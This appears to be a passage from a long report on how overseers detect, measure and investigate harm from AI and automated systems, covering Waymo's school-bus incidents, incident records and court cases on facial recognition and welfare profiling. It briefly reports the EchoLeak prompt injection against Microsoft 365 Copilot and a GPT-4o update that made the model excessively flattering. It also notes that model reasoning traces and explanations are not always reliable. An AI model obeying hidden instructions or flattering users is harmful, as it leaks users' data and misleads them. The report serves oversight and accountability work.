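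Suppose 1,000 people a year die of sepsis in a region, and a faulty system adds another 30. Nobody can tell which 30 of the 1,030 would otherwise have lived, so no doctor has a particular death to report. The yearly total won't reveal them either, because chance alone typically moves a figure of that size by about 32. Over ten years the extra deaths would reach 300, against typical chance variation of about 100. An analyst might then notice the rise, but would still have to rule out other causes, such as an ageing population. Comparing hospitals that use the system with similar ones that don't could give an answer much sooner.

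Small losses can also stay below a legal threshold. If a credit model overcharges 200,000 borrowers by €30 a year, together they lose €6 million a year, but no single borrower has suffered serious harm to property. According to Sidhu and colleagues, how to count harm that one model spreads across many people is an open problem.

The EU Act covers some harm of this kind as a "widespread infringement", which a provider must report within two days of becoming aware of it. But somebody first has to establish that the overcharging happened and broke the law. The lender and the model's developer may each hold only part of the evidence, and possibly neither has compared customers with similar finances.

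An overseer therefore has to regularly recheck randomly chosen cases to find this kind of harm, rather than wait for an incident report.

### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose two companies run self-driving cars and report every crash.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 280 | 256 |
| Distance driven | 100 million km | 50 million km |
| Crashes per million km | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Motorways: crashes per million km | 1.0 (80 in 80 million km) | 0.8 (16 in 20 million km) |
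| Cities: crashes per million km | 10 (200 in 20 million km) | 8 (240 in 30 million km) |

On the same type of road, Company B's cars crash less often per kilometre than Company A's. The difference in cities is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, but the difference on motorways could be. The overall figures are misleading. Company A has had more crashes, but its cars have driven twice as far. Company B's overall crash rate per kilometre is almost twice as high because it does most of its driving in cities, where both companies' cars crash far more often.

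A rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. The right unit of exposure depends on the system and might be kilometres for a car, patients for a sepsis model or decisions for a benefits system. Choosing a unit is harder for a general-purpose assistant, because an hour spent drafting birthday invitations offers fewer chances of serious harm than an hour spent running code on a hospital's computers.

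Before calling a system worse or safer, an overseer needs to know the exposure for each version and each important setting, and how severe the incidents were, since one death is worse than ten scratched bumpers. To judge whether people would be better off without the system, it needs the same figures for whatever the system replaced, such as human drivers on the same roads.

Even a rate can mislead if the share of incidents that people report changes. Suppose a system causes 200 incidents a year and a new law raises the share reported from 10% to 50%. Reports will rise from 20 to 100 a year, although the system is no more dangerous. A company that looks hard for near misses may also report more of them than a careless competitor. When reports increase, an overseer should find out whether the definition of an incident, the law or the effort to find incidents changed too.

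A company may have no reported incidents simply because its system has been used little. Even if 300 patients are treated without a death, the true death rate could still be 1 in 100.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the summary gives only the number of incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether frontier models are becoming safer, because that number also depends on how much the models are used. Developers usually track usage because they charge for it, and a regulator could ask for those figures along with the incident reports.

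## How does an investigation reconstruct a failure?

An overseer may know that a system has failed, and how often, without knowing why. Investigators try to establish what happened, what caused it and what would prevent it from happening again. Air-crash investigators have done this for decades, and most of their method also works for machine learning systems. But the method depends on records the provider may not have kept and access it may not want to give.

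### The steps

Suppose a hospital uses a machine learning system to rank patients waiting for a brain scan. The system puts Maria near the bottom of the list, and she dies of a stroke before her scan. An investigator would probably work through eight steps.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The hospital and the provider stop deleting logs and save a copy of the model, its settings and the software around it. This comes first because the provider may be about to release a fix that overwrites the faulty version.
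2. **Fix the timeline.** The investigator puts the records from the system, the scanner and the ward into one sequence, after checking that their clocks agree. If the ward's clock runs four minutes fast, a nurse may seem to have ignored a warning that hadn't yet arrived.
3. **Identify the version.** The investigator finds out which model, threshold and instructions were in use when the system ranked Maria, since today's may be different.
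4. **Replay the case.** The investigator gives the same version the same information. If Maria comes out near the bottom again, the investigator can start experimenting. If she doesn't, the record is incomplete or the system's outputs vary.
5. **Test rival causes.** The model may underrate strokes in younger women, a nurse may have typed the wrong symptom, or the scanner may have been broken all day. If correcting the symptom moves Maria to the top of the list, the typing error mattered.
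6. **Look at staff and management.** Perhaps a doctor used to check the bottom of the list every hour, until a manager cut the post because the system seemed reliable.
7. **Recommend changes.** Each recommendation goes to somebody who can carry it out, such as the provider, the hospital or the regulator.
8. **Check that the changes worked.** Somebody reruns Maria's case and others like it on the new version, and then watches the results in live use.

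The fifth step is easy to skip because people tend to accept the first plausible cause. An investigator can test a cause by asking why similar cases went well. If nurses mistype symptoms every day and patients rarely come to harm, the typing error can't be the whole explanation.

### What a learned system adds

When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often find the faulty line of code, correct it and show that the error is gone. A machine learning system may have no such line. An investigator can still change one fact at a time and rerun the case to see whether the result changes. This shows which facts mattered, but not why the model treats them as it does.

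Even the developer may be unsure what caused a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Five changes can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways. An investigator who removes one change at a time tests only five of these combinations and may miss a fault that any of several pairs can produce.

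Many systems also give different answers to the same question. Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. If an investigator doesn't have these settings, a single replay proves little. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of its answers to a certain question. The chance that 50 replays all look fine is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An investigator would need 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

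An investigator can replay a driving incident by feeding the car's recorded camera images to the old software to see what it would do. But if the replayed car brakes where the real one accelerated, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would have reacted, and the investigator has to estimate their reactions with a simulator.

Investigators cannot reconstruct a failure if the version of the system that failed no longer exists. A provider that releases a new model every few hours may see little reason to keep them all. A system with an external memory can also change between releases, so investigators need the memory as it stood at the time of the failure, as well as the model.

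### Which records should a provider keep?

Ezell and colleagues set out the records that investigators need to examine an incident involving an AI agent. They say the less sensitive records belong in the first incident report, while the company should keep the more sensitive ones and hand them over on request.

| | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing private | Everything that went into and came out of each component, with times and identifiers |
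| The system | The exact version, and settings such as temperature and seed | Training methods and data, test results, and a change log for every version |
| Tools the agent used, such as a browser | Which tools and versions, and what they allowed the agent to do | Each action it tried, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

These records help investigators separate three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools or the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use this last term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

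They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would disclose the recipient's private data without the recipient doing anything. Copilot's filters did not catch the instructions, but the public notices don't explain why the model followed them. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults might need different repairs. The model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working through a task, could help show which fault occurred, but it isn't always reliable, and neither are the explanations a model gives on request.

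Companies often delete the most useful records quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some business customers, it kept nothing. Many harms take longer than 30 days to discover. For example, a person wrongly refused a loan may take months to find out that an agent handled the application.

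Keeping these logs forever would create a different danger, since they contain people's medical questions, business plans and passwords. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep them for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigating, and set a longer one where mistakes are likely or serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. That seems a sensible compromise, but nobody has yet shown how many more causes investigators would find with these records.

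### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates air crashes and selected accidents on roads, railways and water. Federal law lets its investigators enter an accident site, inspect companies' records and issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. The NTSB publishes the probable cause and sends recommendations to whoever could act on them, but it can't fine a company, order a recall or take a vehicle off the road.

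The NTSB is small, so it relies on what it calls the party system. It invites organisations whose staff or products were involved to join the investigation and supply technical experts. A party's representatives can't be lawyers or insurers. They help collect and check the facts and may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

The manufacturer's engineers usually know the product better than anyone else, but they work for the organisation with the most to lose, so their account may be biased. This risk is greater with a learned system, because the manufacturer may be the only party able to run the old version. It helps if another party has its own evidence.

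The NTSB separates learning from blame partly to get candid answers. Federal law bars the use of the board's report in a civil claim for damages, much as the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would protect developers' reports. Claimants can still use much of the factual evidence, and courts have their own ways of deciding who should pay. It also helps that the NTSB has no regulatory authority, because a regulator that investigates an accident may have to judge its own rules.

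In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report also gave the driver's inattention as the immediate cause, but it identified three other faults that charging the driver would not have corrected: Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, its managers supervised safety drivers poorly, and the state's oversight was too weak.

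The drawback of this independence is that people can ignore the result. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, lists six recommendations, dating back to 2015, for which the NTSB had rated federal transport officials' response unacceptable. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, still thinks such recommendations are useful, because they record what the industry ought to be doing and the board tracks who has responded. A final report also takes a long time, typically 12 to 24 months, during which a provider may replace the software many times.

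### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly failed to stop. The NTSB is investigating, as is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls.

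| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district writes that it has documented 19 violations |
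| 1 December | Another car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it wrong information |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from the press. The notice that opened its inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), relies on one media report of the incident in Atlanta. The car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged that there had probably been other incidents.

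Waymo explained the failure in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form manufacturers file when they recall a product. Its software had long included a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear the road. If this explanation is right, the fault came from a new component interacting with an old one, and testing either alone might have missed it.

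Waymo owned all the recalled vehicles and had finished installing the new software more than three weeks before it filed the recall form, so no one had to bring a car to a garage. The form still mattered because it put the company's account of the cause on the public record, where others could compare it with events.

Waymo says the first incident it links to the August release happened on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. But it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then went on, whereas the Atlanta car stopped. The two descriptions might refer to one event or two, so an investigator would compare the car's identity, location and time before counting them.

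The rollout creates a similar problem, because two Waymo cars on the same street could have had different versions of the software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the Austin school district, which complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the software. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so those five violations do not necessarily show that it failed. Investigators would need to know which version each car had to tell whether the old fault was involved.

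According to Waymo's own dates, every affected car had the fix by the time of the 1 December incident, so a missing fix can't explain it. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that the school district believed the incident showed the programming changes had not solved the problem.

### The remote worker's answer

The best-documented incident happened shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March, reconstructs it partly from video.

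A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car's software then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there were no crashes.

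In this incident, the car had stopped correctly and moved after a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo's recall report describes a different fault, in which the software wrongly calculated that the car should get out of the bus's way. The November fix could therefore have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented this incident.

It would be easy to stop at the worker's mistake. Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is meant to prevent that. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system within safe limits, and asks why the people and equipment that should have kept it there did not. An analyst works through five stages:

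- gather the basic facts, including the harm or danger and the safety limits that the system broke
- draw the control structure, which shows who was supposed to control whom or what, and what information came back to them
- examine each part of that structure, asking what it did and why this seemed reasonable at the time
- look for weaknesses that affected several parts, such as poor communication or pressure to keep the service running
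- recommend changes and set up a way to check them.

Applied to 12 January, the method would produce questions like these. The NTSB has not published answers to them.

| Part of the system | What it should have done | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The car's software | Kept the car still until the stop arms went in | Why could one wrong answer release the car when its cameras faced an active bus? |
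| The remote worker | Recognised the signals | What did the screen show, and how long did the worker have? |
| Waymo's managers | Designed a safe procedure and watched for errors | Did they test the question on workers, or require a second opinion near schools? |
| NHTSA | Made sure the recall removed the danger | Could it have tested the fix before the January incident? |

If the worker's screen showed a blurred picture taken from a bad angle, retraining the worker would not help, because the next one would see the same picture. If the picture was clear but the worker had been answering questions for ten hours, Waymo should review how long its shifts are.

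An investigation should also examine managers' decisions. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo about the Austin violations. In that letter, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Koopman reports that Waymo refused to pause the service. He asks what evidence a company should need before it takes its cars off the road, and whether outsiders should have a say, which replaying the software cannot answer.

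CAST's list of questions can grow without limit, and two analysts may draw the control structure differently. CAST also does not rank the causes, so it gives little help to an official who can fund only one improvement. The full method is probably not worth the time for a simple fault that one test can reproduce.

### Did the fix work?

NHTSA opened its recall query because most of the incidents it had identified in the first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA now wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

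NHTSA's notice gives no total, but other figures allow a rough minimum. Austin had documented 19 violations by 20 November, and five of them came after the letter of 5 November, so 14 came earlier. If NHTSA counted those 14, at least 15 incidents must have happened after the fix for these to be a majority. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that Austin's total had reached only 24 by mid-January. At most ten of Austin's incidents up to then can therefore have followed the fix, and at least five others must have happened later or in another city. (News reports in November 2026 still gave Austin's total as 19, which was a year out of date.)

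So the fix did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, but it may have made this much rarer. Waymo finished rolling out the fix only about two months after the wide release of the faulty software, and almost a year before the query. Suppose its cars met 20,000 stopped buses before the fix and illegally passed 20, then met 120,000 afterwards and illegally passed 30. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen by three quarters, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000.

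Waymo's safety chief, quoted by Education Week (2026), was confident that its cars were "superior to human drivers" around school buses. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Outsiders can't check either comparison without knowing how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA's letter of December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), required Waymo to provide those figures.

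According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo also points out that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to see the violation and act on it. The first incident that Waymo tied to the August software did not lead to a citation. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to the cameras on its buses, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. Schools were also on summer holiday for part of the period since March.

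| Question | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Did cars pass stopped buses after the fix? | Yes. Video shows it, and NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after the fix |
| Did a remote worker's wrong answer come before one incident? | Yes, according to the NTSB's preliminary account |
| Did the August software cause the earlier incidents? | Waymo says so for 12 citations. Neither agency has published a test of this |
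| What caused the other incidents after the fix? | Unknown |
| Did the fix reduce the rate? | Unknown without the number of encounters |
| Could the cars have behaved this way before August? | Waymo says the fault first appeared with that release. Koopman raised the question, and the public evidence doesn't settle it |

At least seven incidents are also missing from the 12 citations, because Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. These incidents may have had a different cause or may not have led to a citation.

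An investigator could sort the later incidents by what the car did. Some cars may have stopped and then moved off without contacting a remote worker, which would suggest that the old fault remained. Others may have moved after a remote worker answered. A third group may never have detected the bus's signals. Each group would need a different repair, and a single count of "incidents after the fix" doesn't show which one matters most.

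### What can an investigator demand?

NHTSA can answer many of these questions because it can require companies to provide information. In its December letter, it told Waymo to identify the software on each car at the time of each incident, in enough detail to capture every update. It also asked for a list of every relevant design change since March 2020, with the date and reason, and any changes planned within the next 120 days. For each incident, Waymo had to supply the car's video and a recording of any remote assistance, and explain how the software had reached its decision. Waymo also had to provide a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users.

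A company that does not answer NHTSA's request fully and on time faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Ignoring a single request for 30 days could cost about $836,000. That is a small sum for a company of Waymo's size, but NHTSA can also go to court to force the company to comply.

The power has limits. Waymo may withhold documents covered by legal privilege, such as advice from its lawyers, but it must list them and explain why. It can also ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, in which case the public sees a redacted copy. In the letter, NHTSA asks Waymo to make the reconstructions and doesn't ask for a copy of the software that it could run, so it still depends on the company's account of what the software was doing.

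Investigators without legal powers have to accept whatever terms a company offers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an August 2026 inquiry at OpenAI by three outside researchers. They had six days on the premises, and OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information from their report.

It can still be useful for a company to invite outside investigators. They can start within days, while a regulator is still drafting its questions, and engineers may talk more freely to fellow researchers than to officials. But a company can decline to invite anyone, and it has the most reason to decline when the evidence is most damaging. Investigators who want to be invited again also have a reason to soften their criticism.

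METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, has proposed fuller terms. METR published the proposal on 28 July 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. After a serious incident, independent researchers should ideally lead the investigation, or at least review it in depth. They would be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
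- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environment to reconstruct events
- interview staff
- search the training data with automated tools, for example to see how often something similar had happened during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. This comes closer to a real test of causes than anything in NHTSA's letter, because the investigators could run the experiments themselves. It would be expensive, since it would require retraining at least part of the model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

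METR addresses its proposal to the companies, which can refuse it. A legislature could instead give an investigating body the right to this access, as American law does for the NTSB, though there are several objections to that.

One concern is security, because a model's weights are valuable to thieves and an investigation may uncover weaknesses that attackers could use. Every extra copy adds to the risk, but investigators don't need to take a copy away. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting them work at the company's site or through a specially controlled connection, which would also help protect users' private conversations.

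The power to compel answers may also make people less candid. A company that knows an agency can force it to answer will probably have its lawyers write the answers, and engineers who might have talked informally will wait for a subpoena. This problem seems manageable, since the NTSB has subpoena powers and still gets technical help from the companies it investigates. That is probably partly because it investigates to learn from accidents rather than to assign blame. An agency that could also fine companies for what it found might get much less help.

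Companies may also keep fewer records if an investigator can seize them. A right of access should therefore come with a duty to keep records for a minimum period, long enough for slow harms to appear. Without that duty, the most careful companies would have the most to hand over, while a careless company might have no records to provide.

The hardest objection to answer is that an agency may not have the staff to analyse what it obtains, which would make its access of little use. Few people can do this work, and many of them work for the companies under investigation or depend on those companies for access. The NTSB borrows the manufacturer's engineers, but it also employs enough specialists to notice when those engineers are wrong.

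A legislature could limit the cost by reserving compulsory investigations for deaths, serious injuries and near misses that could easily have caused either, and leaving lesser failures to voluntary arrangements. The school bus incidents would be borderline cases. No Waymo car had hit a child while passing a bus, but an investigator who had to wait for such a collision would have missed the best chance to prevent it.

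## What can courts, parliaments and public auditors establish after harm?

Courts, parliaments and public audit offices can demand evidence that a private investigator would have to negotiate for. Judges can order parties to hand over documents, parliamentary committees can question ministers under oath, and audit offices can inspect a ministry's files. Most of the people who run these bodies are lawyers, politicians or accountants. They have been good at establishing whether an authority broke a duty, skipped a check or ignored a warning. They have rarely found out why a model gave a wrong answer, although several of their most important findings did not depend on this.

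### Which version is the court judging?

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled on his case in August 2020, according to the official summary of *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, records that the supplier typically released a new version of its algorithm every year. The supplier had therefore probably released at least two newer versions by the time of the ruling, and testing the latest one might have told the judges little about the one Bridges encountered.

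A party that reruns a disputed decision in court should first have to show that it used the same system version, threshold and inputs as the original. The other side can ask for these through disclosure, in which each party shows its opponent the relevant documents. If the provider objects that they are trade secrets, a judge can often limit access to the lawyers and experts in the case.

Disclosure can't recover a version of a system that nobody kept. In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it doesn't, and loses records that can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the loss. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost records were damaging, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

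The duty to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is expected often starts too late. Suppose a council replaces its benefits model in March and deletes the old version, and Anna first complains about her rejected claim in May. If the council had no reason to expect a lawsuit in March, it probably did nothing wrong. Anna needed a rule that made the council keep records, such as the dossier proposed in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, before anyone complained.

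### Whose expert?

Judges who can't assess technical evidence themselves rely on expert witnesses, and in English and American courts each side usually hires its own. Bridges relied on Anil Jain, a computer science professor at Michigan State University, who had no access to the data used to train the police's software. The police relied on Paul Roberts, who could see the data but worked for a subsidiary of the software's maker, NEC. Roberts described the data in general terms but said that its exact sources and make-up were commercially sensitive.

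A court can also appoint its own expert, as Dutch and German courts often do. American federal judges can do so under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but seldom do. A court's expert doesn't work for either party and may be able to examine confidential material that a company won't show its opponent. But a judge without technical training may simply adopt the expert's conclusion, so both parties should be able to see the expert's tests and ask questions about them.

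### What the South Wales Police had not checked

The police used their system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras scanned faces in a crowd, and the software compared them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If it found a match, an officer looked at the two pictures before deciding whether to stop anyone. The system may have scanned about 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, almost all of them of people who weren't on a watchlist.

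Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The Court of Appeal held that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. It also found fault with the police's data protection assessment, which wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. But the judges rejected his argument that the system was disproportionate, reasoning that its potential benefits were great and its effect on Bridges was small.

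His third successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider whether a policy might discriminate, even by accident. Face recognition software is sometimes less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities. The lower court had dismissed this ground in 2019 in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, finding "an air of unreality" in the complaint because nobody had shown that this particular software was biased.

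The appeal judges in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* wrote that this put "the cart before the horse". The duty exists to make an authority look for information it might otherwise overlook, so an authority that has never looked can't defend itself by saying it has found nothing.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, describe the three checks the police relied on. The first was that an officer reviewed each match. The judges answered that people make mistakes too, and that a reviewer is no substitute for finding out whether the software is biased.

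The second was the police's own statistics. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men. The police attributed the difference to two women on the watchlist with unusually generic features. They also reported that 98.5% of false alerts concerned "white north European" people, and concluded that there was no racial bias. The judges rejected this analysis because it left out everyone the cameras had scanned without triggering an alert.

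| | White passers-by | Black passers-by |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 10 |
| False alerts | 90 | 30 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 75% | 75% |
| False alerts per 1,000 faces scanned | 1 | 3 |

The software is three times as likely to wrongly flag a Black passer-by as a white one. Someone who saw only the alerts would conclude that it treated both groups alike, because three quarters of the alerts are false in each group and most of the false alerts concern white people. The police couldn't calculate the last row for their own system because it automatically deleted the faces that matched nobody. This protected people's privacy but destroyed the evidence needed to test for bias in live use.

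The third check was the supplier's assurance that its training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Balanced training data doesn't show that error rates are equal, and nobody outside the company could confirm the assurance. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the judges accepted that the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their own duty.

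The judges ruled against the police because they had "never sought to satisfy themselves", either directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges did not decide whether Jain or Roberts was right, because the case was a judicial review, in which a court examines whether an authority acted lawfully and does not normally settle disputes between experts.

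The Court of Appeal also noted that there was no clear evidence of actual bias. The public therefore learned that the police had not checked for bias, but not what a proper check would have found. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of later software used by the South Wales and London forces. At the threshold the police were using, the test found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. These results can't establish how the 2017 version performed.

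### What the Dutch government would not show

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined records from Dutch tax offices, municipalities and benefits agencies to find people who might be committing fraud. Each warning sign in a person's records added points to a total. If the total passed a cut-off, analysts looked at the case and could issue a "risk report", which the government could keep for two years without telling the person.

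Campaign groups and two individuals sued, arguing that SyRI used data mining and deep learning, a form of machine learning, to profile whole neighbourhoods. The government replied that SyRI was only a simple decision tree. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court said it couldn't tell which side had described the system correctly. The government had kept the risk model secret because it feared that fraudsters would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

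| What the government argued | What the judges could not verify |
|---|---|
| SyRI used a simple decision tree | How anyone had built the tree, and what its steps were |
| Inspectors had validated the risk model | How they had done so, or what they had found |
| Analysts removed false alarms | How they made the final selection |
| Each participating agency checked that its data were necessary | Whether the whole project was proportionate, since no independent body reviewed it beforehand |

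The missing information decided the case because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a government that interferes with people's private lives to strike a fair balance between its aims and their rights. The judges couldn't find that balance in a law whose safeguards nobody outside the government could verify. They saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example between fraud and an immigrant background, but did not find that it had. They thought this risk was greater because the government had used SyRI only in "problem" districts.

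The ruling was fairly narrow. The Hague District Court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI would be effective. It did not forbid risk profiles, and it assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time. But the court was judging the legislation, which left room for deep learning and let officials adjust the risk model later. This avoided the version problem, because the government couldn't save the law by proving that the current model was simple.

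Fraudsters learn to avoid detection, so the government had some reason to keep the model secret. But the judges objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". An independent body with the power to inspect the model confidentially might have been such a safeguard. The only outside check before a project was a steering group whose advice wasn't binding and whose members came from agencies with an interest in fighting fraud.

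### Who has to do the testing?

Maxwell and Tomlinson see the two rulings as part of a trend in which courts make governments, not the people affected, test for discrimination. Their other example is *Ewert v Canada*, which Canada's Supreme Court decided in 2018. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess his risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law required the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known for years about concerns that such tools might be culturally biased, but had not researched whether they were. Ewert won without having to show that any of his scores was wrong.

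Putting the burden on the government is sensible, because it has the money to test a system and can refuse to buy one that nobody is allowed to examine. A claimant often has neither the data nor an expert. The claimants in Bridges and Ewert could both point to known problems with similar tools, but Maxwell and Tomlinson think it less clear how much testing a court would demand for a new kind of system with no such history. They suggest that the reasoning in Bridges and the purpose of the equality duty arguably support a demanding standard even then.

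These cases also depended on duties that bind public authorities. A private company that ranks job applicants has no general duty under the British equality rule to investigate its software, although it must not discriminate. The judges in the three cases also did not have to work out how much harm an error had done, which a court must do before awarding compensation.

### Compensation under the EU's new liability rules

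The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for an injured person to win compensation for a defective product. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Lawyers may well argue about which directive covers a system sold in 2025 and substantially modified in 2027.

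The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or the money someone loses when a bank wrongly refuses them a loan. However bad the council's system was, Anna couldn't use the directive to claim her hardship grant.

Maria died of a stroke after a hospital's software put her near the bottom of the list for a brain scan. To win compensation from the software's maker, her family must show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused that harm. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

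A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. That would be a generous defence for software that changes every month, so the directive removes it if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the maker's control. The maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It also controls changes it authorises others to make, so it would probably still be liable if it had told the hospital to retrain the model on local patients' data. If the hospital substantially modified the software without the maker's consent and put it back into service, the hospital could become liable as its manufacturer.

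When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The maker is therefore unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the system learned the dangerous behaviour in the hospital.

The maker can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose the hospital bought new scanners and the unchanged model began to underrate strokes. The AI Act would require no new assessment, but Maria's family could argue under the Product Liability Directive that the maker should have corrected the model.

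Two rules limit this argument. A product isn't defective merely because its maker later released a better one. A maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. EU countries may restrict this defence under certain conditions.

The maker would still hold most of the evidence, so the directive lets the judge order disclosure and, in some situations, presume part of the family's case.

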